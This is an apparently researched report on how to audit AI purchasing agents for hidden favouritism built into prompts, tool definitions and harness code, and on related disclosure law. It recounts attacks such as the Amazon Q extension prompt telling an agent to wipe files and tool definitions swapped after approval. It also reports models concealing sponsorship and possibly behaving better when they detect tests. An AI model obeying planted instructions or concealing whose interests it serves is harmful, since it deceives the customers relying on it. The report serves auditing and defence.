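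The models often did not disclose the sponsorship. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. Asking an agent whether it has a sponsor is therefore a weak test. Some models also treated customers differently. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor, so an auditor should run the swap test with several kinds of employee and several order sizes.

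A prompt can influence the choice without mentioning sponsorship. When Song and colleagues added a line saying that the less favoured retailer usually sold cheap products, five models chose the favoured retailer 7.4 to 22.5 points less often. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured whichever identity the experimenters assigned them, whether or not it was their true one, so a vendor that tells its agent "you are A's purchasing assistant" might create a preference for A without giving any rule about suppliers.

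The auditor should also check labels in the data. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), found that shopping agents penalise items labelled "Sponsored" and favour items that the platform endorses. If the harness adds "recommended supplier" to A's offers, the auditor should remove that label in one of the tests.

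To test the code around the model, the auditor can compare the program's selection with what the model would select from the full list. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) made a similar comparison with sellers on Amazon. The models gave most weight to ratings and price, while Amazon's program for choosing the default seller heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. In such a case, letting the model see all the offers would make the result fairer.

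Component replacement shows which part causes the preference, but not why someone built it that way. It also requires the vendor's files, or at least its help. A company that can't get either can still measure S and F from outside and ask the vendor to explain them.

### What the tests can miss

**Text added on the provider's servers.** A proxy records what leaves the harness, so it misses any instructions the model's provider adds afterwards. Those instructions do affect the swap test's results, but the neutral harness uses the same provider and receives the same hidden text. Any favour in that text therefore cancels out in F, and the auditor will attribute it to the model itself. If another company also hosts the model, or the auditor can download and run it, comparing that copy with the provider's may reveal the hidden text's effect.

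**Customers and dates.** A harness can behave differently for one customer or on certain days. If it favoured A on one day in a hundred, tests on five randomly chosen days would have about a 5% chance of including such a day. Even the large survey by Pouryousef and colleagues covered few dates and sent its queries from one location. Continuously recording the agent's real work covers more conditions than a single audit can.

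A test of supplier A against supplier B can't detect favour towards a beneficiary the auditor didn't think of, such as supplier K or a freight company that delivers for both A and B. Testing every pair of suppliers would produce false alarms. Twenty suppliers make 190 pairs, so at 5% significance a fair agent would trigger nine or ten on average. Song and colleagues dealt with this by fitting one rating for each website from all the comparisons together and correcting for the number of ratings they tested. An auditor could use such ratings to choose a few names for swap tests with new data, though this would still cover only the names in the catalogue.

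**Test accounts.** A trial account may lack the order history, saved memories and settings that trigger the preference. A model may also detect from invented suppliers that it is being tested, and behave better. Separately, the version under test may not be the one customers use. The closest substitute for real use is a copy of the company's own account, with real supplier names and past orders, plus software that stops each order before it reaches a supplier.

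## Who can change the harness, and how changes can be traced

A swap test measures the purchasing agent as it was on the day of the test. If someone edits a tool description the next week, a clean result no longer covers the agent the company is using. If the test finds a preference for supplier A, the company still has to work out who introduced it. In both cases, the company needs to know who can edit the harness and to have a reliable record of what they changed.

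### Six routes into the harness

| Who | What they can change | What access they need |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's staff | Prompts, tool definitions and code | Permission to edit the source or publish a release |
| The operator's administrators | Configuration and the choice of tools | An administrator account |
| Whoever controls server-side settings | Downloaded prompts, ranking weights and feature flags | Access to the settings server, without any new release |
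| Whoever runs an outside tool server | That server's definitions and results | A connection that someone has already approved |
| Authors of plugins and skills | Instructions and tools that the harness loads | A user or administrator who installs their package |
| Intruders | Whatever the stolen access covers | A stolen key or a security flaw |

A skill is a folder of written instructions that the agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of job. A plugin can bundle skills with connections to tool servers.

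Even a well-meant edit by a vendor's staff can be hard to notice from outside. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make its answers shorter. The line made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Other changes that spring had affected different groups of users at different times, so the combined result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A hidden instruction that led an agent to place a few extra orders for A would attract fewer complaints than one that made its code worse.

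Administrators decide which outside tools an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only a workspace's owners or administrators can add a custom tool server in the business versions of ChatGPT, and each employee must then link an account before using it. An ordinary employee therefore can't add a server that favours a particular party, but an owner or administrator still can.

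The people who run a tool server can write general instructions as well as tool definitions. ChatGPT has read these instructions alongside the definitions since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, so an auditor has to capture both.

### The Amazon Q compromise

In July 2025 an intruder got a prompt into an official release of the extension that connects Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

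SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports the intruder's claim to have started with a pull request to the extension's public repository on 13 July and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held a GitHub token, which is a password for programs, with wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to commit code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

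A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it did no damage. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure doesn't show how many received 1.84.0.

This was attempted sabotage rather than a covert loyalty, since the prompt didn't steer the agent's choices toward anyone's interests. But an intruder with the same access could have added a sentence recommending one company's products, and there would have been no missing files to reveal it. Checking whether version 1.84.0 came from Amazon would not have exposed the tampering, because it did come from Amazon.

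A later flaw in the same product could be exploited from the customer's side. Amazon Q ran configuration files from a software project without asking the user, according to OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026). So anyone who could place a file in the project could run code on the user's machine.

### Definitions that change after approval

Someone who runs a tool server can change what the model reads without breaking in. An administrator approves the server once, but the harness fetches its tool definitions again from time to time. If the definitions have changed since approval, the model reads the new text. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull.

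In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious tool had a harmless definition at first and changed it later. According to Willison, some programs at the time showed users a tool's first description but did not alert them when it changed. He considered this part of the problem fixable because a harness can easily compare the new text with the old.

The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, leaves that comparison to the harness. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), a harness is told that a tool list has changed only if it subscribes to such notices. The server sends these notices, so a dishonest provider could withhold them. The new version also recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order. This makes two captures easier to compare, but if one server offers ordering tools for both A and B, whichever it lists first will stay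 first.

A marketplace can check what a provider sends to users. OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them in its directory for ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company then scans each plugin's tool server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. When a check flags a change, users keep the old text. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them.

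OpenAI seems to have been stricter before. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to a tool description had not reached ChatGPT and was told that OpenAI stored definitions as a reviewed snapshot, so any change needed a new version and another review. The automatic process is more convenient, but a check designed to catch malicious text would be unlikely to block a description that praises A's service.

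Freezing the text doesn't stop the provider from changing what the tool does, either. Tool calls still go to the provider's live server, according to another thread on the same forum, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. A tool that compares suppliers could keep its approved description and start leaving supplier B out of its results.

### How often the text changes

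The harness's own developers often change its text. Paixão and colleagues compared consecutive releases of the five coding agents they studied, ignoring differences such as the date or version number. They found a change in the instruction text or tool definitions in 544 of 1,867 comparisons (29%).

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source harnesses, four of them also in that study, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. If every release had an independent 29% chance of changing the text, the chance that ten releases in a row left it alone would be

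0.71¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Even at the slowest of those rates, ten releases take less than seven weeks. The actual chance varies between agents, but the text an auditor captures in the spring is unlikely to match the text the model receives in the summer.

The median edit changed between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. In a request as long as Claude Code's, 1% is about 740 characters, enough for several sentences about suppliers. The length of the text is a poor guide to how much has changed, because developers delete nearly as much as they add. Across the five agents, they added 306,176 characters in whole segments (roughly, sentences) and removed 263,685, a net gain of 42,491.

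A few changes are very large. Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool that looks up other tools when the model needs them, and the request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later. An auditor who captured one request a week would have had about a one-in-seven chance of seeing the short version.

The developers often don't record why they changed the model's instructions or tools. For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues grouped the edits that changed these into 496 units, mostly pull requests, and read the explanations attached to them. In 48% of the units, developers explained the change to the instructions or tools. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying programming work, such as a new feature, and in the remaining 10% they gave no reason. Of the 24 units that altered the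 rules on permissions and risky operations and gave a reason, two mentioned safety.

An investigator who finds a tie-break sentence in an agent like these would therefore have a roughly even chance of finding a stated reason for it. The researchers recorded what developers wrote but could not verify their motives, so the stated reason might be untrue.

### Review and pinned versions

Six safeguards can limit or record changes to a harness.

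| Safeguard | What it shows | Who must be trusted | In use for agents in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a second person | More than one person saw the change | The reviewers, and anyone who can bypass them | Yes, widely |
| Pinned version | The installed release is the chosen one | The publisher, and the servers the release contacts | Yes, at the user's choice |
| Cryptographic hash | The text matches a recorded copy | Whoever recorded the hash and whoever compares it | For some skills and releases, but not required for MCP tools |
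| Signature | The holder of a key approved this exact text | The key holder, and the program that checks | For some skills, but not part of MCP for tools |
| Public append-only log | Everyone sees the same history | The people who watch the log | Barely begun for tool definitions |
| Remote attestation | A machine started a particular program | The chip maker, and whoever examined the program | In some cloud services, but not part of MCP |

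A code-hosting service can block a change until someone other than its author approves it. Of the 496 units in the release study, 440 came through pull requests, where colleagues can comment before a change takes effect. The other 56 went directly into the code, and 38% of those had no stated reason, compared with 7% of the pull requests.

A pull request doesn't prove that anyone read the change carefully. In the projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, the median review took less than four hours. A review requirement, such as the one xAI promised after the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, also has to cover every route by which changes can enter the software. Amazon's release process accepted code that someone had committed with a stolen token.

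Vendors can add automated tests to the human review. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that, after the quality problems in April, Anthropic announced that every change to Claude Code's system prompt would have to pass a broad set of tests for each model. Wider testing had shown that the line about shorter answers lowered quality by 3%. A line that only gives tied orders to A would not lower quality, so a quality test would not detect it.

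Pinning a version means installing one exact release and refusing automatic updates. Without pinning, a harness may replace itself with a new version. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show a session in which Qwen Code updated without the user doing anything. Pinning gives auditors a release that won't change while they test it.

Pinning also preserves whatever is wrong with the chosen release. AWS had to tell customers to remove version 1.84.0 because the intruder's code remained in installed copies. A company pinned to that version would have kept the code, although pinning to an earlier one would have avoided it. Pinning also covers only the installed files, so the harness can still download new prompts or definitions from an outside server.

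### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or text. SHA-256, a common kind, produces 256 bits however long the input is. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same SHA-256 hash.

When the company approves the definition of A's ordering tool, it could record a hash of that definition and recompute it before every session. If someone changed "places an order with supplier A" to "places an order with supplier A, the most reliable choice", the two hashes would differ and the harness could stop.

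A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing*, a design note from a small open-source project, describes one hash for a tool's argument schema and another for its description. A program that relied on those two would miss a change to the tool's other labels, such as a false claim that it only reads data. No hash of a tool's definition covers the code on the server, so the line in postmark-mcp that copied emails would not have changed the hash.

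Hashes are routinely used for ordinary software. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 with its instructions for removing that version. Hashes are also starting to be used for agents' instructions. An optional MCP extension lets a server supply skills, and the server lists a hash for each file, according to Arcade's *Skills Over MCP explained*. The agent framework fast-agent refuses any file that doesn't match its listed hash. The extension was a draft when Arcade wrote about it, but the Model Context Protocol group that maintains it says it is now final.

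Tracing is less developed for changes to tool definitions. A proposal, SEP-1766, would require every MCP server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each of its tools. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), though MCP Hangar's developers had already built the core of the proposal into their own product. Even if MCP adopts it, a server that changes a definition can publish a new hash to match, so the harness has to keep the old hash to detect the change.

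A digital signature adds an identity to the hash. The provider of a tool keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can sign a text, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose a scheme of this kind for MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface:

1. The provider signs the complete definition, including the description, the schema, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.
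2. The harness checks the signature and can hide or block the tool if the check fails.
3. The harness compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version number is new, or the text has changed under the old number, it asks for approval again.
4. After approval, it stores the new version number and hash.

This would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. A definition under this scheme can also include a hash of the formal description of the server's interface, but that hash stays the same if the server's code starts doing something else behind the same interface. The scheme also depends on users reading what they approve. If definitions change as often as the coding agents' text does, many people will probably approve the changes without reading them.

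ETDI is still a proposal with demonstration code. The July 2026 version of MCP tightened the rules for logging in to servers, which closes one security hole, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. That version's change list includes no signatures for tool definitions, and no title on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals mentions them. In March 2026, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed another signing scheme as an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, which was due to expire in September.

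Signing has gone further for skills. NVIDIA has adopted a format in which one signature covers a skill's whole folder, including its scripts. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says the signature is meant to let users check that the folder has not changed since it was signed.

### Public logs and remote attestation

A signature doesn't prevent a vendor from signing two definitions and sending a fair one to the auditor and a biased one to the company. A public append-only log makes this harder. In a simple version, each entry eₙ receives a hash that also covers the hash before it:

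hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Anyone who has saved a recent hash can tell if someone later changes an earlier entry, because every hash after that entry would change too. If the company's harness accepts only definitions in the log, the vendor has to record the biased definition where the auditor can find it. The log can hold just the hashes, so the vendor doesn't have to publish private prompts.

Somebody has to watch the log and ask about unexpected entries. Watchers must also compare their copies in case the log's owner shows them different versions. Web browsers already rely on such logs to detect fraudulent website certificates, but the use of logs for tool definitions has barely begun. Assay listed checking signatures against a public log as pending.

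Remote attestation lets a company check whether the vendor's server is running the program that the company or its auditor approved. When a machine that supports this starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. The company sends a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The company checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved program's hash. Because the random number is new each time, the vendor can't reuse an old answer.

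Large cloud providers rent out machines that support attestation. In 2024 Apple combined attestation with a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. A purchasing vendor could do the same, but the company would learn little from the hash unless someone it trusted had read the source code and confirmed that the code produces the approved program.

Attestation also has technical limits. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some processors, which would let an attacker forge an attestation. The hash normally covers only the software loaded at startup. If the harness later downloads new supplier weights, the hash stays the same unless the vendor designed the system to include them.

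### When the vendor holds the key

Suppose the vendor of the purchasing agent wants to favour supplier A. An employee writes "a trusted supplier with excellent service" into the description of A's ordering tool and leaves B's description plain. A colleague approves the change. The vendor signs the definition, enters it in a public log, and runs the harness on hardware that supports attestation. The company using the agent pins the version and checks the hash, signature, log entry and attestation. All four checks pass, and the agent still gives A 90% of the tied orders.

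The signature is valid because the vendor signed exactly this text. It shows that nobody has altered the biased definition, but not that the definition is fair. The other technical checks also establish only that the company received what the vendor intended to send. These checks would protect both the company and the vendor against an intruder who tampered with the definition along the way. Bhatt and colleagues state that ETDI assumes the user and the harness are honest and treats only the tools as suspect.

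The checks still leave evidence against a dishonest vendor. The vendor could not easily blame an outsider for the sentence without admitting that someone had stolen its key or broken into its systems, and it could not quietly delete the log entry after a complaint.

To protect the company from the vendor, someone other than the vendor has to judge the text and hold the signing key. An independent auditor could run a swap test on each release and sign its hash, and the company could refuse any release without that signature. The signature would mean that the auditor had found no favouritism, within the limits of the test. The company would have to check the signature outside the vendor's harness, because the vendor could make its own harness skip the check. One ordinary swap test takes 780 runs, so an auditor could hardly examine several releases a week. Either the vendor would have to release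 less often, or the auditor would have to concentrate on changes that could affect a choice between suppliers.

### From a change to the person who made it

If A's share of tied orders suddenly rises in March, the company can list everything that changed shortly before, including releases, downloaded settings, tool definitions and skills. It can then repeat the swap test with the versions from before and after each change until it finds the one that introduced the preference.

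If the cause is in the vendor's own files, the repository records which account made the change. Searching the repository for the suspicious sentence may not find the responsible commit, because a programmer can switch the model to a different prompt file by editing one line of code, without adding any of the new text in that commit. Paixão and colleagues therefore gave an AI agent the captured requests and the project's history, and asked it to find the commits behind each change. Human reviewers checked a sample of 798 links the agent made between changes and commits, and found that 795 were correct.

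The account recorded for a change may not show who made it. At Amazon, the intruder used a token that belonged to the company's own build system. Tracing a change this way also requires access to the repository. Claude Code's repository is private, so outsiders can compare releases to work out when a sentence appeared, but only Anthropic can look up who added it.

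## What providers disclose and what the law requires

A company that buys its purchasing agent from a vendor can't search the vendor's repository for an instruction that favours supplier A. It can read what the vendor publishes and demand what a law or contract entitles it to see. Both sources usually give more information about the model than about the harness.

### The prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish

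The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies. Only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their leading systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed none.

Anthropic also keeps its old versions online, so outsiders can see what changed and when. The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to treat all politicians and parties "with the same willingness to answer, the same effort, and the same tone". Because the prompt is published, anyone can use a swap test to check whether the model does this. The same text reveals that some questions addressed to the Fable models go to Opus 5 instead, a decision made outside the model.

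These prompts are for chat products. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the text as the main prompt for the claude.ai website and the mobile apps. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts of its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

Even for chat, the published text is incomplete. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, its answer included rules that were not on Anthropic's page. According to the model, the software adds a separate block of text for each feature that is switched on, such as memory, web search or file creation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Willison's 2025 finding that the published prompts left out the tool descriptions. The Opus 5 prompt also names six reminders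 that Anthropic may insert during a conversation but does not include their wording.

Outsiders depend on captured requests and on what employees happen to mention to learn what instructions the agents receive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff said the company made the cut because its newest models work better with less instruction. A customer who heard about the cut would still not know which rules the company had removed.

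xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began publishing its prompts after the Grok incidents of 2025. Its repository covered more than chat. It included the text that xAI puts in front of developers' own prompts when they use Grok through the programming interface, which is the kind of text that OpenAI kept hidden from developers using GPT-5. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI showed that nobody had updated the prompt repository since 18 November 2025. It is hard to believe that the company left every Grok prompt alone for ten months. In July 2025 Willison had urged xAI to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use, because the manual process had already missed some text.

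### Grok Build and the uploaded folders

SpaceXAI has been more open, releasing the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, on 15 July 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), the release includes the code that assembles the model's input, interprets its replies, runs its tools, and loads plugins, outside tool servers and subagents. Readers can therefore inspect most of the places where someone could hide a loyalty, but not the settings and text that stay on the company's servers.

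The day before the release, users had learned that running Grok Build in a folder could upload the entire folder to the company's cloud storage. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) relays one user's report that it had uploaded passwords, private keys, documents and photos. The company disabled the feature, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. Willison had seen no official explanation.

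The agent was sending its users' files to its maker, but nobody has shown why, so the episode doesn't establish a covert loyalty. Users discovered the uploads before they could read the code. Publishing the code helps people check later versions for similar behaviour, as long as the company keeps publishing it. A company can stop, as Google's move from Gemini CLI to a closed successor shows.

### Thirty agents in the AI Agent Index

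*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Twenty-three of the agents were fully closed. The developers of the other seven, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Browser Use, had published the harness or the framework beneath it.

The gaps were largest on safety. The researchers found no public information for 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350) and 56% of entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). For agents that automate work inside companies, the group closest to the purchasing agent, the figure was 66%.

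Only four of the 30 products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index documents outside testing for only three. Customers also can't count on seeing what an agent is doing, since only ten displayed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning.

The index relied on public documents and correspondence, and the researchers did not test the agents. A missing entry means the researchers found nothing published by the developer, who may still have done the work. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised agents, such as one that only buys office supplies.

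Staufer and colleagues describe another problem with agents that businesses build on someone else's platform. The platform's provider can't foresee how each business will use its agent, and the business can't inspect the model. In the chair example, the company's IT department, the agent's vendor and the model's developer might each know only about its own part.

### Which rules reach the harness

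Vendors with something to hide are the least likely to disclose it voluntarily, so the legal duties matter more. The table compares the main rules and proposals as of December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Model | Harness | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on federal purchases, with the budget office's memo | Federal agencies and their vendors | Yes | Prompts and filters, if the agency asks | Partly, through its outputs |
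| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | Yes | The developer's own system prompt, under a voluntary code | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for AI systems | Companies that supply or use the system | As a component | In detail only for high-risk uses | Yes, but with few duties for ordinary uses |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes | Not directly | Possibly, through liability |

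#### Federal purchases in the United States

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order's definition of a language model does not mention the software around it.

The neutrality principle comes close to banning hidden political loyalties. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that hid a prompt instruction protecting one politician would probably violate the principle.

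The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) explained how agencies should apply the order. It extends the requirements to models inside other software, so they would cover a purchasing agent sold to a federal agency. Every agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. An honest vendor could supply all four without revealing its system prompt.

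An agency that wants more may also request system prompts, details of content filters, and any controls added by a vendor that did not develop the model. The last item fits the purchasing vendor. The examples given are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters, and they don't include tool definitions or orchestration code. An agency could argue that these are controls too, but a vendor that disclosed only what the examples list would leave them out.

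The policy concerns truth and ideology, so its neutrality principle would not cover a rule that gives tied orders to A. It also exempts national security systems, although the gravest scenarios for secret loyalties involve military systems. The budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

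#### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to its preamble, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. By that reasoning, the purchasing agent is a system, and its harness is most of what the vendor added to the model.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the models, and must describe the models' abilities and limits to vendors that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these duties requires a vendor to disclose its own prompts to customers.

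Writing a prompt doesn't turn the vendor into a model developer either. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes how they intend the model to operate and includes "the system prompt". The measure refers to one system prompt, though a developer may have a different one for each product. It does not mention tool definitions, and it does not cover the prompts of other companies that build on the model.

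The legal duties for an AI system depend on how people will use it. The strictest ones, which the EU is phasing in, apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Suppliers of these systems must document the main design choices and what the system optimises for, and the system must keep automatic logs. If documents and tests are not enough, authorities can obtain the source code. These rules would cover a loyalty in the harness of a high-risk system, but buying furniture is not on the high-risk list. Systems intended to influence elections or voting are on it, but someone hiding that purpose would be unlikely to declare it.

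For an ordinary purchasing agent, the main duty is to make clear that people are dealing with AI. The vendor does not have to explain whose interests the agent serves. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that received the right chairs at the right price would have difficulty proving significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

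#### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. The proposals, none of which is law, would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a June draft that left most companies deploying AI outside its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted. Trahan has since revised the bill.
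- **MONITOR Act.** Under Senator Adam Schiff's bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The purchasing vendor could presumably change its harness without approval, because it isn't releasing a model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

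The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft fits covert loyalties poorly because they are intended by definition. The person harmed is also usually the customer, not a third party, although supplier B might qualify as a third party.

Evaluators working inside an AI company could examine that company's own agents and might find a loyalty in a product like Codex or Claude Code. They would have no obvious reason to visit the firm that sells the purchasing agent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but those auditors would have no obvious reason to visit the firm either. These measures respond to the dangers of very capable models, but a harness can favour A even with a model of modest ability.

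### The duty of loyalty

The law has dealt with disloyal human purchasing agents for centuries. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a benefit from the other side of a deal unless the principal consents after the agent has disclosed the important facts.

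A British case, *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners*, resembles the chair example. Cedar negotiated the purchase of a hotel in Monte Carlo for the buyers, who paid €211.5 million. The seller paid Cedar a €10 million commission, which Cedar did not properly disclose to the buyers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers, who did not have to prove that they could have bought the hotel for less. A similar rule for software would let the chair company recover whatever A had paid for the favour, even though the chairs were fairly priced.

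It is hard to identify who owes the duty. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the software can't be a legal agent. Its vendor can, but only if the vendor has agreed to act on the customer's behalf and under the customer's control. A firm that only sells software is normally an independent seller acting in its own interests. A firm that runs the AI agent on its own servers and places orders in the customer's name looks more like a broker, and a court could treat it as one whatever the contract calls it, though courts have not settled the point.

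Legal scholars disagree about whether to extend the duty. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Jack Balkin earlier proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that such companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users.

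An AI agent that serves both a platform and a customer can have conflicting loyalties. If the vendor of a purchasing agent earns commissions from suppliers, it can't be wholly loyal to the customer unless it gives them up. In many places, agency law lets one property broker act for both buyer and seller if both give informed consent. The vendor could likewise disclose that suppliers pay it and let the customer decide whether to accept the arrangement. However, informed consent depends on disclosure, and there is no standard form of disclosure for AI agents.

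### Undisclosed advertising

Advertising law already requires some of this disclosure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission may consider an endorsement deceptive if the endorser has a financial or other material connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that isn't clearly disclosed. In the EU, companies that give consumers search results must clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking.

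Neither rule depends on where the favouritism is built in, so both could cover a paid preference in a prompt, a tool description or sorting code. In that respect, they suit deployed agents better than the laws on frontier models do.

Both rules have gaps, though. The EU rule protects consumers, so it may not cover chairs bought for a company. It also concerns payment, so it might not apply if the vendor's owner wanted A to do well but wasn't paid to favor it. Both rules were designed for communications that somebody sees, but an agent that orders from A without asking may show the employee no ranking or endorsement. They also barely cover a political loyalty that nobody paid for and that promotes no product.

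### The case against publishing everything

If vendors had to publish their prompts, tool definitions, code and settings, anyone could look for favouritism. Vendors can raise several objections.

One objection to disclosure is that it can weaken security. An attacker who knows which phrases a filter blocks can avoid them, and a fraudster who knows that orders under $25,000 need no signature can ask for $24,900. This objection is weaker for agents installed on customers' computers, because users can already capture the requests.

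Suppliers could also exploit published rankings. If the rule against very cheap offers were public, every supplier could bid just above its cutoff. The buyer would lose some low prices, but a public rule would still be fairer than one that only A knows.

Vendors also worry about competitors copying their work. The study of eleven harnesses by Barbaste and colleagues suggests that keeping code private only partly prevents this. Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names verbatim and can import Claude Code sessions and settings, and OpenHands can read Claude Code plugins. Outsiders can observe these features without the source code, so these examples don't show that publishing the rest would be harmless.

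The commercial value of the code is also uncertain. The smallest harness in the study has about 100 lines, and its reported results on a standard programming test are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, though the results come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which better tools, memory and intermediate software improved an agent's results, while the system prompt alone did not. If that holds more widely, vendors would give away little by publishing prompts and much more by publishing orchestration code, where a loyalty is hardest for customers to detect.

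Finally, the requests that a harness assembles contain customers' own documents, prices and messages. No vendor could publish them without betraying those customers.

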